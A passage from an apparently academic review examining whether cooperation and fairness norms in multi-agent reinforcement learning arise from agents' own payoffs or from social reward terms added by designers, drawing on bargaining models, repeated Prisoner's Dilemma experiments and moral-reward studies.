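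Members of a group can really be in competition, for instance when they depend on the same limited food. Even then, selecting agents by how well they compete within the group has a large effect, because it rewards them for bringing others down. This is explicit in a companion paper, *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2013), where agents maximise the sum of the differences between their own payoff and everyone else's. Agents that maximise their lead over others already have a competitive concern for others' payoffs, although the paper presents the model as assuming no concern for them at the start.

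Two other features of the model help the winner. Agents can punish only those who contributed less than they did, so generous members escape the punishment they sometimes receive in experiments. The selfish agents change their behaviour at random whenever their profit drops, rather than looking for the most profitable behaviour. Hetzer and Sornette attribute part of the selfish agents' defeat to these random changes, so selfish agents that learned from experience would be harder to beat.

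### Learning to split a resource

The model most favourable to fairness does not require visible preferences, assortment or competition between groups. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* uses a version of the Nash demand game in which two players each demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5 units of a 10-unit resource. If the demands total 10 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Selfish players care only about their own share. Fair-minded players subtract from their own share a quarter of the gap between the two shares, whether they are ahead or behind, so their α and β are both 0.25.

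Players form random pairs and stay together for 50 rounds. They don't know each other's type. Each keeps a running estimate of how often the partner makes each demand, starting from random beliefs, and chooses the demand that looks best on that estimate. The average totals over 50 rounds were:

| Player | Against a selfish partner | Against a fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 228 | 223 |
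| Fair-minded | 236 | 234 |

Fair-minded players earn more against either kind of partner, so they take over under any process in which higher-earning types grow faster. In simulations with 200 players and random starting mixtures, they took over in 990 of 1,000 populations.

Fair-minded players have an advantage partly because they settle faster. Two of them reach a stable pattern after about 2.8 rounds, compared with 6.1 for two selfish players, and they waste less of the resource on the way. The rest of the advantage comes from holding out longer against high demands. A selfish player who expects the partner to demand either 5 or 7.5 gives in and demands 2.5 once the chance of 7.5 reaches 50%. A fair-minded player holds out until it reaches about 71%, because being behind makes the small share even less attractive. When a mixed pair ends up with an unequal split, the fair-minded player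 gets the larger share more than three times as often as the selfish one.

This is compatible with the finding that selfishness is stable when preferences are hidden and pairs form at random, because Alger and Weibull assume that agents have already reached an equilibrium, whereas Torsell's agents spend their first rounds finding one. Torsell's selfish players also don't plan ahead, and in this model a preference for fairness makes up for that. Players with a weight of 1, who demand half unless they are certain of the partner's demand, earned 240 against selfish partners and 244 against partners with a weight of 0.25. A selfish player with the foresight to demand half every time would earn about the same.

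The game also favours equal shares. A selfish player who considers all three demands equally likely expects 3.3 units from demanding half and 2.5 from either of the other demands. Even two selfish players ended up with equal shares in 82% of runs, so most of the fair outcomes didn't require a taste for fairness. When the possible demands were 4, 5 and 6, the advantage of being fair-minded almost disappeared.

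Torsell cautions that the result covers only two types and one game, and that inequity aversion may be a handicap in other games. The result does show that a two-sided aversion to inequity can spread through individual success alone. But Torsell gave aversion to being ahead the same weight as aversion to being behind, and the stubbornness comes from the latter, so the model doesn't show whether aversion to being ahead would survive by itself.

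### The conditions behind each result

The table compares the conditions under which a social preference spread in each study.

| Study | Are preferences visible? | Who meets whom | What selection counts | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, sorted groups | No, only rewards | Cooperators meet cooperators | Own return | A social term that supports cooperation |
| Wang and colleagues, shared network | No, only rewards | Random, but all five share one network | The group's return | In Cleanup, a liking for others' rewards |
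| Alger and Weibull | No | Like meets like, to degree σ | Own payoff | Acting as one would want everyone to act, with weight σ |
| Güth and Napel | Yes | Random | Own payoff | Aversion to being behind (and to being ahead, if one weight covers both and ultimatum games are common enough) |
| DiGiovanni and colleagues | Yes | Random | Own payoff minus the cost of complexity | Altruism or spite, depending on the games |
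| Hetzer and Sornette | No, only contributions and profits | Groups of four | Payoff relative to the group | Aversion to earning less than one's contribution deserves |
| Torsell | No | Random pairs that stay together | Own payoff | Aversion to inequity on both sides |

The last column holds several different moral ideas, which would lead to different choices in particular cases. Agents that act as they would want everyone to act will accept a less equal outcome if it raises the total enough, while agents that only mind being behind will take everything from someone who can't object. So it would be misleading to say that selection favours fairness, as if fairness were one thing. Aversion to being ahead, the part of inequity aversion that most resembles concern for others, has the weakest support. In these models it reaches a noticeable level only when it is tied to aversion to being behind,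 as in Torsell's model and in Güth and Napel's version with a single weight for both.

Only some of the conditions in the middle columns carry moral assumptions. If children stay near their parents, relatives will meet often, and a modeller who measures how often and puts the figure into a model is adding a fact about the world. A modeller who sorts agents by how much they clean, because the sorted groups then cooperate, is adding a judgement about what agents ought to do. Both conditions are assortative matching and have the same mathematical form, but in explaining the origin of a norm, it matters whether the condition would hold if nobody wanted the norm.

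An experiment could separate the two by letting assortment arise inside the game. For example, new agents might start near the agents they were copied from, or agents might leave groups where they earn little. Wang and colleagues suggest studying a version of their sorted groups in which the sorting emerges by itself. If a social term then evolved under selection on each agent's own return, the designer would have supplied neither the term nor a rule for recognising cooperators.

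## Evidence from agents given no social term

Agents that learn only from their given payoffs test the payoff-only claim most directly. If they learn to cooperate or divide things fairly, they do so without any concern for others, so nobody has to explain where such concern came from. Ken Binmore, a critic of inequity aversion, has a theory of why such agents might learn to do this.

### Fairness as a choice among equilibria

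Binmore thinks the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor model of social life, because people mostly deal with the same partners repeatedly. The folk theorem, which several game theorists found independently in the early 1950s, shows that an outcome can be an equilibrium of the repeated game if it gives each player more than that player could secure with the others doing their worst. The players must also be patient enough and able to see what the others do. Everyone follows the same plan, and anyone who departs from it gets only the punishment payoff from then on.

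In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) describes Adam and Eve choosing separately between a boxing match and the ballet. If both go to the boxing, Adam gets 2 and Eve gets 1. If both go to the ballet, Adam gets 1 and Eve gets 2. If they go to different places, they get nothing. When they face this choice every evening, alternating is an equilibrium that gives each an average of 1.5, but always going to the boxing is also an equilibrium. Their payoffs give them a reason to keep to whichever pattern they have, but don't determine which one it should be.

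Binmore treats fairness as a convention for choosing among equilibria, much like a country's convention of driving on the left or the right. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* breaks the theory into three claims: lasting conventions are equilibria, cultural transmission and competition between groups favour the efficient ones, and people use fairness norms to choose among those that remain.

The selection rule itself appears in Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*. Suppose Adam and Eve can grow 10 apples a day together, while alone Adam would have 2 and Eve none. Any split that leaves both better off than this can be an equilibrium. Binmore's rule picks the one where

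(Adam's share − 2) / w_A = (Eve's share − 0) / w_E

and w_A and w_E stand for how much worth their society attributes to each.

| Worth, Adam to Eve | Adam gets | Eve gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 to 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 to 3 | 4 | 6 |

The worth ratio comes from culture, so the rule alone does not favour equal shares. Binmore expects the ratio to drift until the fair split matches the one that hard bargaining would produce, which here is 6 and 4. Adam gets more because he has more to fall back on. An inequity-averse agent would object to that, but Binmore holds that fairness norms that work "merely help to determine how power is balanced". *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices* points to evidence that harsher norms, which give people different shares according to their group, also persist in some communities.

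Nobody in this theory has to care about strangers, because breaking the convention leaves the person who breaks it worse off. But Binmore's payoffs represent whatever a player pursues, so they are not quite given payoffs. If Adam cares about Eve, his payoffs already include that. Binmore also thinks that people are born caring about relatives in proportion to their relatedness, and that the scale on which they compare one person's gains with another's grew out of this. Family affection plays no part in enforcing the convention.

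### From extortion to cooperation

The folk theorem shows that cooperation can be stable, but not that agents would find it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents rewarded only with their own payoffs would learn to cooperate in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 2. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff for that round by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

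The agents adapt at two speeds. Between games, training changes the weights of their neural networks. During a game the weights stay fixed, but the agents can still adapt through in-context learning. Each network takes the whole history of moves as input, so its behaviour can change as those moves reveal what kind of opponent it has.

Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible result of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced. Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, the standard A2C and a new one. In the new algorithm, the network learns to predict moves and rewards, then favours moves that lead to good results over 15 imagined rounds. The learners came to cooperate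 with each other under both algorithms.

To find out why, the researchers trained agents in stages. Agents trained only against fixed strategies learned to work out the opponent's strategy within a game and switch to the best reply. The researchers then froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation just worthwhile for the other player while keeping the larger share.

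For example, suppose the extorter cooperates with probability 0.75 after the other player has cooperated, and never after a defection. Cooperating reduces the other player's reward by 1 now and adds an expected 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 in the next round, so a patient player does best to cooperate every time. The extorter then averages 1.25 per round and the other player 0.5. In the experiment, the A2C extorter earned about 1.25 and the one trained with the new algorithm about 0.9, slightly less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

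Finally, the researchers trained two extorters against each other. Each faced an opponent that rewarded cooperation, so each became more cooperative, both within a game and from one game to the next. Pairs using the new algorithm reached cooperation this way. A2C pairs moved towards it at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection.

Mixed training combines these stages. The fixed strategies keep the agents adaptive, being adaptive makes them open to extortion, and two agents that try to extort each other end up cooperating. Weis and colleagues checked this account by removing one part at a time:

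- If agents met only other learners, they ended in mutual defection. They had no varied opponents to adapt to and so no reason to become adaptive.
- If agents learned at the start of each game who the opponent was, they also ended in mutual defection. Presumably they could then keep a separate policy for other learners, with no need to test them and respond.

The first of these tests is slightly less well controlled for the new algorithm, because the researchers also replaced the games between random fixed strategies that its networks normally train on first.

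This result supports the payoff-only claim about origins, at least for cooperation, because stable cooperation emerged even though no agent had a social term. The researchers did choose the length of the game and the mix of opponents, and they knew from earlier work that varied populations help. But the fixed strategies cooperate half the time on average, no more than chance, and an agent in the world would also meet strangers with different habits, so a similar mix could exist even if nobody wanted cooperation.

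Whether the agents cooperate also depends on what they gain from it. They mostly defect against fixed strategies that do not reward cooperation. For example, the best reply to a strategy that always cooperates is to defect in every round, and these agents learn to find best replies.

### Learners that anticipate learning

Weis and colleagues build on research into agents that account for how others learn. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, in which an agent calculates how its own behaviour will change its opponent's next learning step. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that ordinary learners kept defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while LOLA agents surprised the researchers by rediscovering tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. M-FOS, a 2022 method, needed no explicit model of the opponent. In 2025 Alexander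 Meulemans and colleagues described how agents move from extortion to cooperation, using separate groups of naive learners and agents that watched them learn. The agents in the 2026 work by Weis and colleagues play both roles at once.

The designer's preferences still enter some of the newest work. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce an agent's learning rule. In use, the rule takes only the agent's own experience and payoffs as input. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent using the rule taught a naive learner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds while itself cooperating in only 16.4%. When two agents both used the rule, they cooperated, and their cooperation rate reached 99.8% in the final rounds.

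The learning rule that produced cooperation between copies was trained partly on a joint reward. Games between copies made up 40% of the basic training, and in those games the researchers credited both agents with the average of their two results. This reward shaped the rule before the agents that use it played, so the finished agents need no social term of their own, and their cooperation can look like another success for payoffs alone. When the rule trained against other opponents, the researchers credited it only with its own result, and it learned to exploit the naive learner.

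*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) changed the payoffs more openly, using a cooperative version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agent that influences the other gets its highest payoff from mutual cooperation. This setup can show that such an agent can lead a selfish partner to cooperate, but not that the original payoffs would have given it an incentive to.

Much simpler learners can also learn to cooperate. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, can converge to a cooperative strategy when an agent plays against itself. The paper calls this collusion. If the two players are firms that cooperate to keep prices high, their customers pay more, so a wider group would not always regard mutual cooperation as fair.

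### Doing without others' rewards

Like Mohamed and colleagues, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, replaced others' true rewards with an estimate, here in games with two players. Their agent learns the value to itself of each pair of actions. It also learns to predict how the other player will respond, and then chooses its actions by

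own value + α × own value if the two players swapped places

where α is a weight. With a minus sign in place of the plus, the same formula gives a hostile policy. The agent switches to that policy for a fixed number of steps when the other player's behaviour has cost it too much, and then returns to cooperating.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, an agent that always used the cooperative formula earned 0.7 against an ordinary selfish learner, which earned 3.7. With switching, the pair earned a total of 5.99 out of a possible 6, whereas two selfish learners earned a total of 2.

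Morri and colleagues leave the reward unchanged, as they stress, but the second half of their formula estimates the other player's welfare, and they describe the whole formula as a rough approximation of social welfare. It serves the same purpose as the weighted-sum form of SVO, but at a later point in the calculation. Their result is therefore evidence that agents can cooperate without access to others' rewards, not that they can cooperate without a social term.

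In their experiments on CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a 4-by-5 grid, one baseline was a kind of independent learner with no social term. It matched the total reward of a method trained on both players' combined reward, and it divided the reward about as equally as the agents with the new formula. Cleaning is less of a sacrifice with two players than with five, since a cleaner that returns to the orchard has only one rival for the apples. Agents could also briefly remove each other from play.

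### How much the future has to count

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out when cooperation is a stable result for agents that learn from their own payoffs. In their basic game, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. The agents remember only the previous round. The most robust cooperative strategy they found is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise.

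Two agents with this strategy cooperate until one defects. The defector saves c. In the next round both defect, which costs the defector the b − c it would have had from mutual cooperation, and after that both cooperate again. With a discount factor of γ, defecting is therefore a mistake if

γ(b − c) > c, or γ > c / (b − c)

With b = 5 and c = 1, γ only has to exceed 0.25. In simulations with those payoffs and γ = 0.999, agents that began by always defecting learned to cooperate.

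In the game used by Weis and colleagues, b = 2 and c = 1, so the condition becomes γ > 1. No agent can meet it, so one round of lost cooperation is too light a punishment. Two rounds would be enough if γ exceeds about 0.62, but an agent has to remember more than the last round to punish for that long. This may be part of why the agents' long memory matters.

Stability alone does not explain which equilibrium agents reach, because always defecting is also stable in the repeated game. Geng and colleagues' agents left it through chance fluctuations in their experience. When agents learned from smaller batches of games, the fluctuations were larger and they escaped sooner. Noise in the learning process therefore helped determine the equilibrium in these runs.

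Learners can also cooperate when each would earn more by defecting. In a one-shot game with b = 2 and c = 1, Q-learners can settle into cooperating more than half the time if their initial value estimates are high enough and they try random actions less than about 29% of the time. They explore too little to discover that defecting earns more. A training run that ends in cooperation is therefore weak evidence by itself that the payoffs supported it.

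### Larger groups

An agent has more trouble making its cooperation depend on that of others when there are more players. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 agents that played the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs with their neighbours in a network. Each agent saw only its opponent's last move. In random networks where each possible link existed with a probability above 0.2, most populations ended in complete mutual defection. Populations cooperated more in sparser networks, where agents had fewer opponents.

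Agents cooperated more when they could choose partners, unless they knew who their opponents were. When they knew this and had a record of only one past move, fewer than 30% of encounters ended in mutual cooperation, because defectors could pick out the agents that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. Longer records largely prevented this drop in cooperation. Agents in the experiment by Weis and colleagues also cooperated less when they knew who they were playing, though apparently for a different reason.

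Geng and colleagues also studied public goods games, where k players share the proceeds of their contributions equally after a factor r has multiplied them. In the ordinary version, agents learn to contribute nothing. Cooperation becomes possible if the environment responds, as it does in Harvest. Suppose r is 2.8 while the environment is healthy and 1.2 once it has degraded, each defector raises the chance of degradation by 1/k, and recovery requires everyone to contribute. Cooperation is then stable if

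k < 2.8 + γ(2.8 − 1.2)

which allows groups of up to four for a γ close to 1. In a larger group, each member's defection does too little damage to the defector's own future.

Reputation can support cooperation among many more agents. In a simulated population of 100, agents learned to help those with a good reputation, which is stable if γ multiplied by the chance of seeing a reputation exceeds c / b. The payoffs gave the agents a reason to follow this norm, but the researchers supplied the norm itself, including the judgement of which actions were good or bad. Agents earned a good reputation by helping and a bad one by refusing, and they refused from the start to help anyone with a bad reputation. They only had to learn whether to help the others.

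Learning from one's own payoffs can also leave a large group worse off than not learning at all. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, placed 640 agents on a ring of 64 patches. Some agents produced a shared resource and others only consumed it. These roles were fixed, and the agents learned only where to move. When all agents moved at random, total welfare was 2,199. When both types learned at the same rate, it fell to 1,977, and in one condition where producers learned faster, it fell to 1,599. The agents crowded around the richest patches, and the crowding reduced their welfare more than the extra resource raised it. Penalizing each agent during training for the crowding it imposed on others recovered much of the loss. This penalty is a social term, though it is more like a congestion toll than a sense of fairness.

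### Cooperation and fair division

In the game used by Weis and colleagues, mutual cooperation gives both players 1, which is both the largest total and an equal split. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the agents had learned to reach the largest total or an equal split, or whether they would still share equally if the largest total required an unequal split. Like mutual cooperation, the extortionate split of 1.25 and 0.5 is better for both players than mutual defection, so by the folk theorem it can also be an equilibrium.

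The two learners probably reach fair terms because they are alike. They have the same payoffs and the same algorithm, and they train against the same mix of opponents, so neither has an advantage that would let it hold out for more. This fits Binmore's view that fair splits reflect a balance of power. When Lee and colleagues paired their learning rule with a naive learner, the naive learner did nearly all the cooperating. Payoffs alone produced cooperation there too, but few people would call the terms fair.

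Bargaining games are a better test of fair division. In *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), two Q-learners played the ultimatum game, taking turns as proposer and responder and learning only from their own shares. The proposer could offer 30%, 50% or 80% of the money, and the responder chose its minimum acceptable share from the same three figures. Agents that learned slowly and gave future rewards a high weight mostly settled on offering and demanding half, while forgetful or short-sighted agents settled on 30%.

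Here too, the responder holds out. After repeatedly getting the low offer, it tries demanding half because it expects more in later rounds. If the proposer gives in, both keep receiving rewards and the equal split becomes stable; otherwise, the responder goes back to accepting less. Zheng and colleagues report that the result holds whether roles are random or fixed, so agents don't need to take turns to reach equal shares.

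The result depends heavily on which offers were available, and an equal split was one of only three. When the lowest offer was 10%, nearly all agents settled on half. When it was 25%, about 80% did, and when it was 45%, agents settled on 45% and half about equally often. The agents had learned to resist offers that were much worse than the next one up, which the researchers had set at half. Someone who dislikes inequality itself would also accept 45% more readily than 10%, so the pattern resembles fairness but can arise without any concern for it.

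*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports a similar dependence on patience and memory in a study of ultimatum players on a grid. Equal division can thus emerge from payoffs alone under some conditions, as it did for most pairs of selfish players in Torsell's bargaining model.

Most of these players are in equal positions, where equal shares are an obvious outcome. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* criticizes models of how fairness evolved on the same grounds, because they mostly equate fairness with equality and leave open what happens when one person has contributed more. The ten apples that Adam and Eve grow together would be a simple test case. Learners might settle on 5 each, on the 6 and 4 that Binmore expects, or on a more unequal split, and only the equal split would match what an inequity-aversion term rewards.

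## Whether an added fairness term undercuts the payoff-only claim

Some agents learn to cooperate or share equally from nothing but their own payoffs. In Cleanup and Harvest, though, the best-known successes came only after a designer had added a social term. This suggests an argument against treating those successes as evidence about where norms come from:

1. Agents that learn from given payoffs alone fail to cooperate.
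2. The same agents cooperate once their reward includes a term that favours equality or other agents' welfare.
3. A person chose that term.
4. Therefore the norm came from the designer and not from the payoffs.

### Testing the steps

Many researchers start from the first premise. In a conference presentation, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, who train agents on explicitly moral rewards, say that mutual defection is the most likely equilibrium for learning agents in social dilemmas and that moral values and norms help people avoid it. But agents can fail for reasons that have little to do with the payoffs.

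Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had pairs of Q-learners play 10,000 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 and mutual defection 2, while a lone defector got 4 and the cooperator 1. Selfish pairs always ended in mutual defection, although cooperation was also an equilibrium under these payoffs. Each agent could see both players' last moves, so both could have followed the rule of cooperating only after a round in which both had cooperated. At the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, an agent earns 30 by keeping to that rule and 22 by breaking it. Selfish pairs did better with other payoffs, reaching mutual cooperation in 21% of runs of a game like Chicken and avoiding mutual defection in 64% of runs of Stag Hunt.

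Similarly, the small language model Gemma2-2b-it learned to defect when Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained it on the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat. A patient player should cooperate in that game, because cooperation earns 3 in every round, while constant defection earns 4 once and 1 in each later round. The training apparently credited each move only with that round's payoff. The premise is therefore true of particular learners in particular games, but it is not true in general, because the other agents reached cooperation without a social term.

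Adding a term that favours equality doesn't always produce cooperation either. In 2023 Tennant and colleagues also trained agents whose entire reward was the equality of the two payoffs. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give the players equal payoffs, so both earned the maximum reward. Pairs of these agents ended in mutual defection in 50% of runs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, 40% of the Chicken-like game and 48% of Stag Hunt, roughly the rate expected from a coin toss. Tennant and colleagues attribute the poor results to stopping training too early, and report that longer runs slowly converge on cooperation. But two agents rewarded only for equality have no reason to prefer cooperation. Inequity-averse agents do, because their reward also includes their own payoff from the game, and 3 each for mutual cooperation is better than 2 each for mutual defection.

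Researchers choose the payoffs, such as 1 for an apple and -50 for a fine, as well as any fairness term they write by hand. If human choice were enough to make a result the designer's own, no training run could show that norms come from payoffs. Why researchers chose the term matters more than the fact that they chose it. Hughes and colleagues took the form of their term from economics, but they picked its weights for giving the strongest results, so the wish for cooperation did influence the choice.

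The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. These agents needed the term in these games, but their behavior also depended on the payoffs. The same guilt term led agents to clean the river in Cleanup and changed little in Harvest. The payoff-only claim is also that norms *can* arise from payoffs alone. A run that includes a social term doesn't test this, so its success isn't evidence for or against it. The argument does establish that such a run isn't an example of norms arising from payoffs alone.

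### Moral theories written as rewards

Experiments can partly answer how much of a result comes from the term, by keeping the payoffs the same and changing the term. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, did this with the four main moral rewards from their 2023 work and a hostile mirror image of each. Utilitarianism judges acts by total welfare, deontological ethics by whether they follow rules, and virtue ethics by character. In these experiments the moral reward replaces the given payoff altogether:

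| Agent | Reward per round | Reward of its mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Sum of both payoffs | Minus the sum |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a player who cooperated last time | +5 for the same act |
| Virtue (equality) | 1 − (gap between the payoffs / their sum) | Gap / sum |
| Virtue (kindness) | 5 for cooperating | 5 for defecting |

The names are generous, and Tennant and colleagues concede that these are very simplified forms of the theories.

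In the 2023 experiments, the utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents learned to cooperate with every opponent in all three games, including the selfish agent that exploited them in every run of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The kindness agent's cooperation is hardly a finding about the games, because its reward doesn't include their payoffs and its behaviour was predictable from the formula. It was also predictable that an agent that weighted equality and kindness equally would behave just like a kindness agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, combining the two rewards makes cooperating the better move against any opponent until equality has more than 62.5% of the weight.

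The 2024 experiment used populations of 16 agents that chose their partners before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Half of each population had one type of reward, and the other half contained one agent of each remaining type. When the majority was utilitarian or kind, about 70% of players cooperated by the end. Cooperation was lowest when the majority wanted to minimise the total payoff. The payoffs and the learning algorithm were the same throughout, so the rewards caused the difference, and a designer could make agents malicious by changing a sign in the reward. *MoralReason* (2025) similarly trains a language model towards whichever moral framework the researcher selects.

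Some effects in these populations were not specified by any agent's reward. Deontological agents cooperated almost all the time, but populations in which they were the majority reached only about 60% cooperation, because they chose aggressive partners that exploited them. Their reward may explain this choice, since an agent can't break the rule against defecting on a cooperator if its partner has just defected. Selfish agents cooperated most, close to 40% of the time, when the majority cared about equality. Yet majorities that wanted equality and majorities that wanted inequality produced similar levels of cooperation overall, so the level of cooperation is weak evidence of which ideal the agents had.

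These cases suggest a better version of the argument's conclusion, namely that the more of an outcome one can work out from the added term before training, the more of it came from the designer. The whole outcome came from the designer for the kindness agent, but less of it did for inequity aversion in Cleanup, where the agents had to learn that cleaning the river closes the gap.

### Five replies

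It is consistent to count the fairness term as part of an agent's payoff, but this saves the payoff-only claim by making it trivial. Economists often use a player's payoffs to represent everything the player cares about. On that view, a designer who adds inequity aversion has set up a different game, in which agents still learn from payoffs alone. Hughes and colleagues themselves describe the term as changing the "effective payoff structure", and a learning algorithm may receive only a single number, which doesn't show how much of the reward came from apples. But the hostile agents of 2024 also learned from their payoffs in this sense, as would an agent with any motive. The claim was interesting because payoffs meant a count of apples or money, which contains nothing about fairness.

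Leaving the fairness term out is also a choice, and Tennant and colleagues note that selfishness can itself count as a moral position. This matters when deciding what kind of agent to build. But to test whether concern for others has to come from outside the payoffs, a researcher needs agents that start without that concern.

A designer can also defend the fairness term as a measured fact about people. If people dislike unequal payoffs, giving agents the same dislike is no more moralising than giving them a limited field of view. If the weights were estimated from human behaviour, this would be a good defence of a model of people, and the model could show how people with such preferences manage to cooperate. It would not show that the result is fair. Envy is the better-measured half of inequity aversion, yet few people would defend fining a rival merely for having more. If experiments had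 found that most people enjoy being ahead, a designer could have included that preference on equally good evidence, and nobody would have called the outcome just.

A preference explains why someone acts, but it doesn't justify the act to those who don't share it, such as an agent that would rather stay in the orchard. Under the payoff-only claim about justification, the reason given to them has to come from the given payoffs, regardless of who thought of the norm. In the five-agent Cleanup runs by Mohamed and colleagues with true rewards, inequity aversion gave the poorest agent its best result, although benevolence produced the largest total. The apples alone therefore give anyone who expects to end up last a reason to favor inequity aversion. But someone still has to decide whether the poorest agent's apples count for more than the total, because the payoffs don't settle it.

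Perhaps, though, the term only helps agents learn. The delay test suggests that it works partly by giving earlier feedback. If it did nothing else, cooperation would have been in the agents' interest all along, and the designer would have supplied a teaching aid and no moral content. One can check this formally with potential-based shaping, the kind of learning aid described earlier. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014), a shaping reward has the form

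F_i = γ Φ_i(next state) − Φ_i(current state)

where Φ_i gives each state a number, called its potential. In the discounted sum over a long episode, each potential that enters with a plus sign at one step cancels against a minus sign at the next. The total then depends on where the agent started and hardly at all on what it did. The paper proves that such a reward leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged, and that no other form guarantees this in every game. Agents may still learn differently, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

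*ARMS* (2026) shows that, for a particular game without chance events, the equilibria also stay the same if, whatever the other agents do, the new reward ranks every course of events for an agent in the same order as the old one. Inequity aversion fails this condition in the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, where a large enough β makes exploiting a cooperator worse than mutual cooperation. Hughes and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that the equilibrium changes, because once agents fine defectors it "has moved to a positive number of cooperators". The inequity-aversion term therefore changes what is in an agent's interest, as well as how soon the agent learns what that is.

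The shaping experiment suggested earlier could use the negative of the inequity penalty as the potential, so that an agent would lose reward when a gap opened and regain it as the gap closed. Even if groups still cleaned the river, the designer might have supplied the norm. A game can have many equilibria, and shaping that preserves them all can still affect which one the agents reach. On Binmore's account, fairness norms serve to choose among equilibria, so a designer who picks a potential because it leads to equal shares has made that choice for the agents.

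The objection also seems to overlook what the agents learned on their own, such as policing the orchard or keeping a distance from other harvesters. These are real discoveries about how agents with a certain aim can achieve it in a certain game, and they could have turned out otherwise. But they don't show whether the aim is right, and the designer still chose it. In the Cleanup population that McKee and colleagues analysed, each extra degree in an agent's target was associated with about two extra degrees in the split it reached.

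Training conditions can also produce unplanned behaviour. The deontological language model was penalised only for defecting against a cooperator, yet it learned to cooperate in general when trained against tit-for-tat. Later, against an opponent that moved at random, it mostly defected after the opponent defected. It may have cooperated so generally in training because tit-for-tat defects only after the model itself has defected.

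The most modest reply is that the objection is correct but does little damage. Every model starts from assumptions, and it is still useful to know that agents who dislike inequality in a certain way will keep the river clean, even if someone had to supply the dislike. This reply is right, and it is the best way to read most of these experiments. Such a result is more informative when the conclusion is harder to predict from the assumption. Anyone would expect agents to cooperate if they get 5 for cooperating, but few people would have guessed that a single envious agent could save an orchard by means of ruinous fines. Summaries of the result also need to include the assumed preference, which is easily left out. In their abstract, Hughes and colleagues present their results as helping to explain "how large-scale cooperation may emerge and persist". The results help explain this only to the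 extent that people have the preference, at weights that have the same effect.

### Several values in one number

Researchers who want to build well-behaved machines deliberately put morality into the reward by hand. Tennant and colleagues argue that an explicit reward is more transparent than training on people's ratings of a model's answers, which leaves the values implicit. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) classes such ratings among the methods that infer moral preferences without specifying a moral framework. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* lists simplicity and lack of flexibility among the drawbacks of the explicit approach. Still, the moral content of an explicit moral reward is easier to recognize than that of inequity aversion, which can be mistaken for neutral economics.

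In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed several dozen papers and found that most did not explicitly state their ethical assumptions. The papers generally compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics, rather than with one built on a rival theory. Vishwanath and colleagues urge researchers to report their assumptions, because others who extend the work may otherwise pass them on without noticing.

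Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, object to using a single reward at all. They argue that combining different moral considerations into one number hides the trade-offs between them and encourages agents to pursue the number at the expense of the values behind it. Values also lack a common scale, so the result depends on the units. The envy weight of 5 from 2018, for example, is a drastic moral judgement presented as a technical setting, because it makes being one apple behind each of the others as bad as losing five apples on every step.

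Ghasemi and Crowley would keep the values as separate rewards. This makes the trade-offs visible, but they acknowledge that it leaves open which policy to choose when none is best on every value. They also discuss a method that pulls an agent's policy towards a template of virtuous behaviour, which adds more moral content than a fairness term does. This is not a problem for their project, because they want agents with good and lasting dispositions and ask researchers to state their value choices openly. But someone who wants to explain where norms come from should add as little moral content as possible.

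### Tests for calling a result a discovery

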